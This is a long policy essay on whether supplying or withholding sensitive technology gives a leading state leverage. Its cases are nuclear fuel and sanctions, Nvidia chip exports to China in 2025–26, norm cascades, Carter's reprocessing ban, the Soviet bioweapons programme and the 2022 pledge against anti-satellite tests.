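Most power reactors are *light water reactors*, which run on uranium that has gone through *enrichment*, a process that raises the share of the isotope that splits easily. Operators must replace part of the fuel every year or two, so a country that cannot enrich uranium has to keep buying from one that can. The seller can then set a condition, such as allowing inspections, and threaten to stop deliveries if the buyer breaks it.

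A customer could reduce its dependence on a supplier by building its own enrichment plant, but this attracts suspicion because such a plant can also make material for bombs. Changing suppliers is hard too. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Nicholas Miller counts 31 countries with working nuclear energy programmes but only 12 that make fuel rods for these reactors. Eleven of the 12 belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree to demand inspections and a promise of peaceful use. If one member refuses a customer, the others will therefore set similar conditions.

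In a 1957 report, the National Security Council predicted that America's lead in civilian nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept controls against military use. In the early 1960s, Washington kept enriched uranium cheap to attract customers to reactors that needed it. From 1978 it sold nuclear goods only to countries that accepted inspections of all their nuclear facilities, including those built without American help. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992.

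Sweden came to depend on the United States almost by accident. It had planned since the late 1940s to produce bomb material as a by-product of generating electricity. But its power reactors used American heavy water, and military use would have gone against the spirit of the two countries' agreement. By 1963, Swedish officials had also worked out that reactors running on American enriched uranium would cost less, though they would bring American inspections. Sweden never built a bomb, and Miller considers this dependence a significant reason but not the only one.

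### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan are the best-known successes of American pressure. Both had hostile neighbours and relied on the United States for protection. They started work on nuclear weapons and then, in the 1970s, began nuclear energy programmes. They also tried to acquire technology for *reprocessing*, which separates plutonium, another bomb material, from used reactor fuel.

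Taiwan imported more than 80 percent of its energy, mostly as oil, and saw nuclear power as a way to reduce that dependence. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands for limits on their nuclear work, most said Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Miller takes this account from a master's thesis, but it is unusually direct evidence of a supplier's influence, since the officials themselves cited the fuel as a reason to accept.

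South Korea needed American equipment and fuel for its first nuclear plant. Canada, which was also negotiating to sell it reactors, threatened to pull out unless South Korea gave up its plans for a reprocessing plant. Both South Korea and Taiwan abandoned their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. Taiwan later resumed some of the work in secret, and in 1988 the United States made it close a research reactor after a senior Taiwanese scientist defected. The pressure had worked, but the United States had to keep watching and apply it again.

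It is hard to say how much credit nuclear supply deserves. Washington also threatened to cut foreign aid and withdraw its military protection, and Miller says these threats played a key role. Bell (2023) lists the civilian nuclear industry as only one source of American influence over the spread of nuclear weapons, alongside military and economic power. A chip company, or a state without allies to protect, would have much less of this other leverage.

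The United States also withheld the most dangerous part of the technology. In the 1970s, when it was giving up reprocessing at home, it opposed other countries' plans to export reprocessing or enrichment technology to South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil, Iran and Pakistan. Miller judges that it at least partly succeeded each time, by blocking the sale or tightening the conditions. A leader can therefore sell one part of a technology and use the influence this brings to stop others from selling another part. In these cases the United States both took part and held back, which the vacuum argument presents as alternatives.

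### When the threat of sanctions works

South Korea and Taiwan might be lucky exceptions. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looked for a wider pattern using data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and a new data set of American sanctions over nuclear weapons. He finds that since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made sanctions a credible threat, sanctions have failed to stop weapons programmes already under way, but the threat of them has deterred other countries from starting one.

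The failures are easier to see than the successes because of a *selection effect*. Suppose ten countries consider building a nuclear bomb. Eight depend heavily on the United States, expect sanctions and never start. The other two have little to lose, so they start anyway and continue despite the sanctions. Someone who counted only the sanctions imposed would find two failures and no successes, although the threat of sanctions had stopped eight countries.

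Miller finds that only insulated, inward-looking governments have pursued nuclear weapons since the late 1970s, as this explanation predicts. In his dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), he argues that a credible threat of sanctions can also stop an existing programme if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk. Taiwan's programme is consistent with this explanation because it began before Congress made the threat credible.

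These findings support the idea that dependence creates leverage, but they support premise 4 less strongly than they appear to. Miller measures economic and security dependence in general. A country that relies on American troops or export markets is vulnerable even if it has never bought a reactor. The leader may therefore be able to get its influence from ordinary trade and alliances, without supplying the dangerous technology.

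A threat also works better if the customer believes that complying will end the punishment. Miller (2019) recommends prompt and meaningful relief once a country agrees to a bargain, even if Washington has other complaints about that country. A contributor to an ISS Forum roundtable on Miller's work cites President Trump's overturning of the Iran nuclear deal as a sign of how tempting it is to abandon a predecessor's commitments. A customer that expects Washington to abandon its commitments has less reason to comply.

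### Whether civilian help spreads the bomb

The goods that give a supplier leverage may also help the customer build a weapon. Political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* uses data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. His related statistical study, *Spreading Temptation* (2009), found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them, even when the help seemed innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist and urged the major suppliers to reconsider what they offer.

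Civilian help could have this effect by training physicists and engineers who can later work on weapons. It can also create an agency with its own reasons to want a bigger nuclear programme, and it provides an innocent explanation for buying equipment that a weapons programme needs.

Suppliers often have other aims that compete with preventing this. Fuhrmann argues in *Atomic Assistance*, according to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary, that governments use nuclear aid to strengthen alliances, limit their adversaries' influence and get better access to oil. One of his cases is American help to Iran from 1957 to 1979. The Iranian revolution ended the friendship between the two countries and most of Washington's influence, but Iran kept what its scientists had learned.

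The same motives make Fuhrmann's result harder to interpret. A country in a dangerous region may attract allies who offer it reactors and may also want a bomb, even if the reactors do not increase that desire. Statistical controls for outside threats reduce this problem but cannot remove it. Four scholars responded to Fuhrmann in an exchange published as *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Kroenig's research links the spread of weapons to a narrower kind of help, the supply of enrichment or reprocessing technology and bomb designs.

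The main statistical challenge is Miller's 2017 study. He compared countries with and without nuclear power reactors in every year from 1954 to 2000. The rows below are counted in *country-years*, so a country observed for ten years counts ten times.

| Power reactors in the country | Chance of starting a weapons programme, per year | Country-years |
|---|---|---|
| None operating | 0.25% | 5,606 |
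| At least one operating | 0.17% | 592 |
| None operating or under construction | 0.20% | 5,418 |
| At least one operating or under construction | 0.51% | 780 |

The link between nuclear reactors and weapons programmes depends on whether one counts reactors still under construction. If one does, countries with reactors were about two and a half times as likely to start a weapons programme. But industrialised countries are better able to build both reactors and bombs. After Miller allowed for industry and income, the odds were only 1.4 times as high, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

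These percentages are based on only about 15 weapons programmes, about four of which began in countries with a reactor operating or under construction. One or two different decisions could have changed the result, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. Miller concedes that rare events limit his tests, but argues that a strong link should still have been visible.

He also looked at countries that were already pursuing weapons. Four of the nine with energy programmes got the bomb, compared with three of the eight without. American intelligence underestimated a weapons programme in about 15 percent of assessments when the country had a reactor operating or under construction, and in about 52 percent when it did not. But it overestimated the programme in 48 percent of assessments when there was a reactor and 15 percent when there wasn't, so reactors seem to have made analysts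 more suspicious without making them more accurate. The United States also had sanctions on countries with reactors in 29 percent of the years they pursued weapons, compared with 9 percent for the others.

Fuhrmann and Miller measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, and more than twenty countries in his data signed one on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Such a country could gain trained staff and research equipment without needing a supplier's fuel. The reactors Miller studied needed fuel for decades. Both findings could therefore be partly right, if most of the danger comes from knowledge and most of the leverage from continuing supply.

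Continuing supply did not always give the United States control. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all acquired nuclear weapons while they had energy programmes. France had chosen reactors that needed no outside fuel, and the United States did not threaten it with sanctions. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, but waived them when other interests seemed more important. South Africa's leaders believed that giving up the bomb would not end the sanctions against them, which were also a response to apartheid. To have leverage, a supplier therefore needs a dependent customer, the will to cut off supply, and a believable promise to resume it.

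### The argument over AI chips

American politicians now face a similar question about the chips used to train and run advanced AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Since 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to the most powerful chips and to the equipment for making them.

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, campaigned against the restrictions for years. In April he said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The argument is that Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia chips will buy from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer. Huawei can then spend the revenue on developing better chips, while Chinese programmers get used to writing software for them. On this view,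 if Nvidia keeps selling, the programmers will keep using its software and China will stay dependent on an American supplier. Nvidia earns money from each sale, so its argument needs support from someone with less at stake.

Critics reply that chip sales would strengthen a rival. On this point, the comparison with nuclear fuel is less favourable to selling. A country cannot make a bomb directly from light water reactor fuel. It must first enrich the fuel further, or burn it in a reactor and separate out the plutonium. An AI chip needs no such step, because the same chip that runs a hospital's software can also help train a model that finds ways to break into hospital systems.

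Chips also create weaker dependence than reactors do. A reactor eventually stops without new fuel, but a chip keeps working for years after delivery. Nvidia could withhold software updates and replacements, and its customers would fall behind, but their existing chips would still run.

The United States sold nuclear fuel while opposing exports of enrichment technology, and it could try a similar strategy with China by selling it chips while denying it the machines to make its own. This is the most coherent case for sales, because China could not easily stop depending on American chips. The strategy requires the other makers of those machines to cooperate. A Senate bill would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

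### From the H20 to the November halt

American policy has changed several times. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within earlier limits on sales to China. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 but agreed in July to let them resume, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

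Late in 2025, after a summit with President Xi, President Trump said he would also allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, the US government began reviewing applications one by one, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips had to pass through the United States, which charged a 25 percent tariff on them. The government approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

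This time Beijing was the main obstacle. In July, Li (2026) described deliveries as negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. ByteDance and Tencent received some H200s in August under Chinese import licences. But James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance, up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

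By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because China had not approved large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Even if all ten approved buyers had received that many, the total would have been 100,000, a sixth of the number waiting in Hong Kong.

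On 16 November, the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent American chips in data centres abroad. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says the rule brings controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. Foreign data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify the users. Sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion also need additional licences. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) expects much closer scrutiny of sales to data centres run by third parties.

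The next day, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no plans to resume. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, so it is unclear how much Washington, Beijing and Nvidia itself each contributed to it.

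### What the figures support

Chinese suppliers have gained market share. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. That figure came from a company that wanted permission to sell, and it covered only one part of the market at one moment. James wrote in August 2026 that it was already too late for Nvidia and that Chinese chips had cornered the market.

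A large market share also does not mean Huawei has replaced what the United States withheld. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing the controls worked, and Huawei has had time to expand since. But if he was roughly right, the H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 outnumbered Huawei's 2025 output by three to one. AsiaOne also reports that Chinese chips still cannot match some of the H200's capabilities.

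Prices are better evidence, because they do not come from either company's publicity. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. Buyers would not pay that if Huawei could supply enough chips of similar quality. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that the export rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. The server price comes from a single unnamed source, and the orders may never be filled in full. Still, both suggest that many Chinese companies wanted more computing power than domestic suppliers could provide.

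These figures count against both the claim that refusing to sell hands the whole market to Huawei and the claim that selling would win the market back. Chinese officials reportedly planned to allow fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training models, and wanted companies to prefer Chinese chips for running them. Huawei would therefore keep many of its customers whatever Washington decided.

Beijing's caution may be a result of earlier American refusals, as Turkey's development of the TB2 may have been, and the reversals over the H20 showed how quickly Washington could change its mind. The events of 2026 therefore cannot show what would have happened if the United States had never restricted sales. They do show that, in general, the more openly a supplier plans to exploit a customer's dependence, the more reason the customer has to avoid depending on it. Taiwan in 1977 had no good alternative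 to American fuel and also needed American protection, while China has neither weakness to the same degree.

The claim that sales strengthen a rival has better support. Chinese companies were willing to pay triple for H200s, and officials wanted to use them for training, where they are most valuable. How much the sales improved Chinese models is unknown. Some of the buyers would have found computing power anyway, by smuggling chips or renting them abroad, so, as with drones, only the capability that the sales added beyond this counts. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers, diverted some of them to China.

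Renting could give the United States more leverage than selling, because a data centre can cut off a customer at once, while a chip already in Beijing keeps working even if the United States refuses to sell more. This makes rented computing more like reactor fuel, since the customer depends on continued supply. But a customer can train a dangerous model before being cut off, and keep it afterwards. The supplier also has to know who the customer is, which the November rule requires data centres to find out.

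Washington may not be willing to use such leverage consistently. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained in November that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to Tang. The United States had likewise waived sanctions on India and Pakistan when those sanctions conflicted with its other aims.

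There is also little sign that the United States tried to use chip sales to influence how China develops AI. The conditions that Reuters describes concerned approved buyers, security and the tariff. Nuclear suppliers require inspections, but these conditions did not require Chinese companies to test their models for dangerous abilities or keep the weights of their most capable models private. More chips might still have made some open releases less likely, since Chinese start-ups publish their weights partly because they are short of chips for serving customers. But the same chips would have helped those companies train stronger models.

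## When other states follow a leader's restraint and when they do not

In the 1970s, the United States used its sales of reactor fuel to influence what other countries did with nuclear technology. It also tried to lead by example, giving up a technology it hoped they would give up too. It had done the same with biological weapons in 1969, and did so again with anti-satellite missile tests in 2022. Rivals may follow such an example, in which case nobody takes the leader's place, or they may see a chance to take it themselves.

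### How a norm is supposed to spread

Finnemore and Sikkink describe three stages in the life of a norm. During *emergence*, campaigners try to persuade governments that some practice is wrong. In a *cascade*, governments copy one another because they want to fit in, look legitimate or think well of themselves. After *internalisation*, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it, as most have with women's right to vote.

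After a norm emerges, it has to reach a tipping point before it cascades, or spreads rapidly among states. Studies suggest that this rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. The campaign for women's suffrage began in 1848, and by 1930 twenty states, about a third of those that then existed, let women vote. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Every state that let women vote before 1930 did so under strong pressure from its own suffrage movement, but some later did so without such pressure.

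Which states join also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state *critical* if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. A ban on a weapon gains little from a country that never made or used the weapon. A cascade needs some critical states but not all of them.

In this account, a great power does not have to go first. New Zealand, Australia and Finland led on women's suffrage, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has explained why norms reach a tipping point or can predict when one will.

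A simple model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978 shows why it is so hard to predict whether other states will follow. Suppose Norland and nine other countries can make drone-swarm software, and Norland gives it up whatever the others do. One country will follow once one other has given it up, another once two have, and so on up to the last, which waits for nine. All ten end up giving it up. But if the country that was waiting for one waits for two instead, nobody follows Norland. An observer would conclude that Norland's example was decisive in the first case and worthless in the second, although the only difference was a slight change in one country's attitude.

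Critics of the three-stage account say it gives too little weight to states that resist. Amitav Acharya argued in *How Ideas Spread* (2004) that governments usually keep the parts of a foreign norm that fit their existing beliefs and drop the rest. Alan Bloomfield (2016) described "norm antipreneurs", who defend the existing arrangement and have an advantage over campaigners because they only need to block agreement. Blocking agreement is easiest in forums that decide by consensus, such as the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

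Margarita Petrova argues that the treaties against land mines and cluster munitions spread quickly because great powers opposed them. If she is right, campaigners can sometimes build a norm without the leading power, and the leading power's restraint may matter less than both its admirers and its critics assume.

Finnemore and Sikkink write that new norms "never enter a normative vacuum" but have to compete with beliefs that people already hold. When Ford and Carter turned against reprocessing, many governments thought it was covered by the right to peaceful nuclear energy that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised.

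### Giving up reprocessing

In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device. Indian engineers had extracted the plutonium by reprocessing used fuel from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States had supplied its heavy water. Until then, most governments with nuclear power had treated reprocessing as normal. They expected uranium to run short, so they planned to recycle plutonium in ordinary reactors and later in *breeder reactors*, which make more plutonium than they consume.

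On 28 October 1976, President Gerald Ford announced that the United States no longer regarded reprocessing as necessary and inevitable. He said American companies should not go ahead with it unless there was good reason to think the world could control the risk of proliferation. He also asked other countries to stop exporting reprocessing and enrichment technology for at least three years. On 7 April 1977, President Jimmy Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely, slowed the American breeder programme, and refused federal support to a large unfinished plant at Barnwell, South Carolina.

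Carter hoped other countries would follow. He told reporters that he was not trying to impose his will on Japan, France, Britain and West Germany, which already had reprocessing plants and lacked America's energy supplies. But his government did put pressure on Japan, which needed American consent to reprocess fuel that had come from the United States. Japan was about to open a plant at Tokai in 1977, and after months of negotiation it got permission to process up to 99 tonnes over two years.

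Carter also proposed a joint study, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which ran from October 1977 to February 1980. Experts from dozens of countries formed eight working groups to compare ways of fuelling reactors and disposing of the waste. American officials hoped the study would show that reprocessing was unnecessary as well as dangerous. But Britain and Japan, which both wanted to keep reprocessing, chaired the working group on it. The study concluded that every fuel cycle could be misused and that technical fixes could only partly prevent this, so countries could cite it as easily to defend reprocessing as to oppose it.

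France and Japan had little oil or gas of their own, and the oil crisis of 1973 had shown how vulnerable this made them. Britain had been reprocessing since the 1950s and wanted foreign customers. Many Europeans also suspected the Americans' motives. The United States had plenty of coal and uranium, so it could do without plutonium more easily than they could, and an international halt would have hurt its commercial rivals.

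Britain and France sold reprocessing to utilities in Japan, West Germany and elsewhere, whose advance payments covered much of the cost of new plants at Sellafield and La Hague. The United States had almost no reprocessing business for them to take. The only commercial plant that had ever operated there, at West Valley in New York, had closed in 1972, and another built in Illinois never worked. Britain and France would probably have won most of the same customers even if Ford and Carter had done nothing.

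Other countries did follow the United States on exports. France announced in December 1976 that it would stop selling reprocessing plants abroad until further notice, and West Germany made a similar decision in June 1977, though it kept an earlier deal with Brazil. This fits Acharya's account well, since both governments accepted that spreading the technology was dangerous but not that their own use of it was.

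The American decision may also have helped Washington press South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan to give up reprocessing. It could hardly have argued that the technology was unnecessary while building a large plant in South Carolina. This benefit is hard to separate from the effect of the threats Washington made at the same time.

President Ronald Reagan lifted Carter's ban on commercial reprocessing in 1981, but no American company took it up. Uranium had turned out to be plentiful, and fresh fuel was cheaper than recycled plutonium. German, Swiss and Belgian utilities eventually stopped sending fuel abroad for reprocessing. Britain closed its newer plant in 2018, after foreign orders ran out, and its older one in 2022. Fewer countries reprocess now, but most of those that stopped did so decades after Carter's ban, and more because of cost and domestic politics than because of his example.

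The countries that continued have also built up a large stock of plutonium. Japan owned about 44 tonnes at the end of 2024, most of it stored in Britain and France. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms as enough for a bomb, so Japan's stock could make about 5,500. Japan has not made one, and inspectors monitor the material. The danger that worried Ford and Carter has therefore grown, but the countries holding this plutonium have so far not used it for weapons.

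### Renouncing biological weapons

President Richard Nixon gave up more than Ford and Carter did, because the United States had a working biological arsenal. On 25 November 1969, he renounced the use of biological weapons, ordered the disposal of existing stocks, and confined research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The army finished destroying its biological weapons in 1973. Nixon made none of this conditional on Soviet actions.

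His advisers thought germs were too slow and unpredictable to be of much use in battle, and that the nuclear arsenal was enough to deter a germ attack. They also saw that a poor country could afford biological weapons but not nuclear ones. A world without biological weapons would therefore favour the United States. This was a judgement about American interests, not a finding that the weapons could not work. Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs sprayed from an aircraft could infect people over very large areas.

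Nixon's decision made a treaty easier to negotiate. Britain had already proposed a ban on biological weapons alone, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time. Moscow dropped that demand in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. It prohibits the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials accepted these terms partly because they had already decided that the United States did not need the weapons.

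The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its own programme, which dated from the 1920s. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe how Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, helped persuade the leadership in the early 1970s that genetic engineering could produce better weapons. From 1973 the government built up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine business. By common estimates, the whole programme employed roughly 60,000 people at its height in the 1980s. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

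In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Several Western scientists found that explanation plausible for years. Better evidence of a Soviet weapons programme came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. British and American experts visited some of the programme's sites in January 1991. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it, about twenty years after its expansion began.

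### Did American restraint cause the Soviet expansion?

According to the vacuum argument, Soviet leaders saw that the Americans had left the field and decided to take the lead. The timing fits, since the Soviet expansion began within about four years of Nixon's announcement. But genetic engineering also emerged in those years, and it would have interested the Soviet military whatever Nixon had done.

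A continuing American programme probably would not have kept the Soviet one small either. A rival's arsenal can be a reason to build more as well as a deterrent. The United States never gave up nuclear weapons, and the Soviet nuclear stockpile grew from about 10,000 warheads in 1969 to about 40,000 in 1986.

Another possibility is that Moscow did not believe Nixon. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying. In December 1991 he toured former weapons sites in the United States with a Soviet delegation. He saw that the programme was gone, but he recalled that his superiors wanted the delegation to report the opposite.

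American intelligence may have encouraged the mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat, wrote in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American biological programme. If he was right, the FBI was undermining the example Nixon had tried to set. A government that doubted Nixon would have seen no American restraint to follow or exploit, and would have thought it was keeping up with a rival.

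Alibek's testimony shows what a scientist inside the programme believed. The Politburo may have known this belief was false and found it useful for motivating its scientists. Nobody has published a document that settles why the Politburo approved the expansion, and it could have had several reasons. Nixon's decision is unlikely to have been the main cause, because the programme was forty years old by then and the scientists and generals who wanted to expand it had their own reasons.

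The more plausible criticism is that the convention lacked inspections, which might have shown each side what the other was doing. They would have reassured Moscow if its fear was sincere and exposed the pretence if it was not. But laboratories are difficult to inspect, because a vaccine factory can use much of the same equipment as a weapons factory. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that they would not catch cheats and would put commercial secrets at risk.

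Nixon's decision still made sense by his own reasoning even though the Soviet Union cheated. He had reasoned that nuclear weapons would deter a germ attack, and this was as true of a large Soviet germ arsenal as of a small one. The decision would have looked much worse if American security had depended on the Soviet Union giving up its germ weapons too.

The convention did influence other states. Finnemore and Sikkink write that established rules on biological and chemical weapons were essential to coordinating sanctions and intrusive inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments that want biological weapons now hide them, and the Soviet story about meat fits the idea that a government makes excuses when it recognises a norm. But although the norm made it necessary for the Soviet Union to lie, it did not stop the country from building the largest programme in history.

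### The pledge not to destroy satellites

A *direct-ascent* anti-satellite missile is launched from the ground, a ship or an aircraft and strikes a satellite without first going into orbit. The United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed a satellite with one. On 15 November 2021, Russia hit one of its own defunct satellites. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* says the fragments endangered the crew of the International Space Station, which included Russians, and the crew of China's station.

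Debris from such tests can stay in orbit for decades. Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* reports that a Chinese test in January 2007 produced more than 3,500 trackable pieces, of which over 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later. The foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from all four countries' anti-satellite tests, 2,773 of them still in orbit. The 2007 test therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the remaining debris.

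On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris pledged that the United States would not conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite tests. Russia and China had long promoted a treaty against weapons in space, which Washington used to oppose without offering an alternative, according to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*. The American government now proposed rules for behaviour, which avoid the problem of defining a weapon. A weapon is hard to define because a satellite that can repair another can also disable it, whereas a destructive test can be recognised by the debris it creates. The State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022).

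Canada joined the ASAT test ban in May 2022, New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). That December, the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment. SpaceNews (2023) reports that 155 countries voted in favour, nine voted against, including China and Russia, and nine abstained, including India.

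Far fewer countries have made the pledge themselves. The Stimson Center counted 34 besides the United States in 2023, and the Secure World Foundation counted 37 in January 2025. In October 2026, the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* still put the number at about three dozen. In a cascade, the number should rise faster as more countries join, but it rose quickly for about a year and then almost stopped.

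Whether the norm has reached its tipping point depends on whether one counts votes or pledges. A third of the UN's 193 members is about 64. The 155 votes are far above that, but only 38 countries, including the United States, have made the pledge. The norm more clearly falls short on support from critical states, since the United States is the only one of the four countries that have shown they can destroy a satellite with a missile to have made the pledge. Most of the other countries that pledged gave up something they could not do.

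### Has the pledge stopped any tests?

No country is known to have carried out a destructive direct-ascent test since Russia's in November 2021. Such tests were already rare, which limits how far supporters could take this as a success. From 2007 to 2021, China, the United States, India and Russia carried out one each. Excluding the United States, that is three tests in 15 years, or 0.2 a year.

If they had kept testing at random at that rate, the expected number of tests in the roughly 4.6 years from the pledge to December 2026 would be 0.2 × 4.6 = 0.92. If tests are independent, the chance of none is *e*<sup>−0.92</sup>, or about 40 percent. A quiet period this long would therefore be unsurprising even if the pledge had changed nothing, so it is little evidence that the pledge had an effect. The chance would fall to 5 percent only after 15 years without a test, in 2037. These figures are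 rough because three tests are too few to estimate a rate well.

States may also have had little interest in testing. The Secure World Foundation argues that these missiles have limited military use, because everyone can see who fired them and the debris endangers the attacker's own satellites. Destroying one satellite also achieves less when an enemy has hundreds that do the same job. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* reaches a similar judgement. A country that has already proved its missile works gains less from another demonstration, and it can practise against an empty point in space or a target that is not in orbit.

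The United States gave up very little with its pledge. It had not destroyed a satellite since 2008, and it has no acknowledged programme of direct-ascent weapons. *How the U.S., Russia and China Aim to Fight*, from the Georgetown Security Studies Review, points out that US Aegis missile-defence interceptors could destroy a satellite, as one did in 2008. The pledge covers only tests, so the United States may still develop such weapons and use them in a war. The country also depends heavily on satellites, so it gains more than most from keeping debris out of orbit.

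Russia and China had reason to see this as a rule that suited the United States. They say they want a binding treaty against weapons in orbit, which would constrain American plans for missile defence. The United States says such a treaty is unworkable and unverifiable. In the Lowy Institute's view, each side offers to accept limits only where it would lose little that it values.

The United States has also done less to promote its own pledge. Congress never made the pledge law, although in 1985 it barred tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow did not conduct them. The United States (2025) called for non-binding measures and rejected binding ones in an October 2025 statement to the UN, but did not mention the pledge. The Lowy Institute found that none of the seven proposals Washington made in July 2026 mentioned it either. *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026) describes stalled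 UN talks and notes that the United States and Israel opposed the main annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space in 2025.

### The competition moves into orbit

The great powers have been developing weapons that the pledge does not cover. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a missile-defence system, later named Golden Dome, that is to include space-based interceptors. China and Russia condemned it, and Raju warned that it gave them and others an incentive to pursue similar weapons. In September 2026, the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, disclosed that the United States already had weapons in orbit. Russia replied that there was still time to stop an arms race (CNA, *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race*, 2026).

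China tested a weapon in orbit in late October. The first report, in The Straits Times' *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026), said the test had left no dangerous debris. Later reports said a Chinese satellite had fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth. It is unclear whether the projectile hit the missile. On 5 December, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said China had tried to mask the test with a launch from the ground, according to Arab News' *China’s ‘brazen’ weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (2026).

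Even if China had made the American pledge, this test would not have broken it, because the weapon came from orbit and did not destroy a satellite. The American weapons in orbit do not break it either. A narrow rule, such as this pledge or the payload limit on drone exports, is easier to define and check, but it leaves governments free to put their effort into whatever lies just outside it.

Meink made a version of the vacuum argument on the same day as Paparo. He said that the United States and its allies had restricted their development of space weapons to keep the rest of the world from building them, but that others had kept testing for decades, and at some point it "just becomes irresponsible" not to respond (Altman, 2026, *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test*).

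Meink is right that American caution did not stop China and Russia, which tested anti-satellite missiles and manoeuvred satellites close to others during that period. But the caution he described consisted mostly of unannounced decisions about what to build. Rivals could not easily check it, and the United States set no rule showing what it expected in return. It was a weaker example than the 2022 pledge, because anyone with a telescope or radar can check whether that pledge is being kept.

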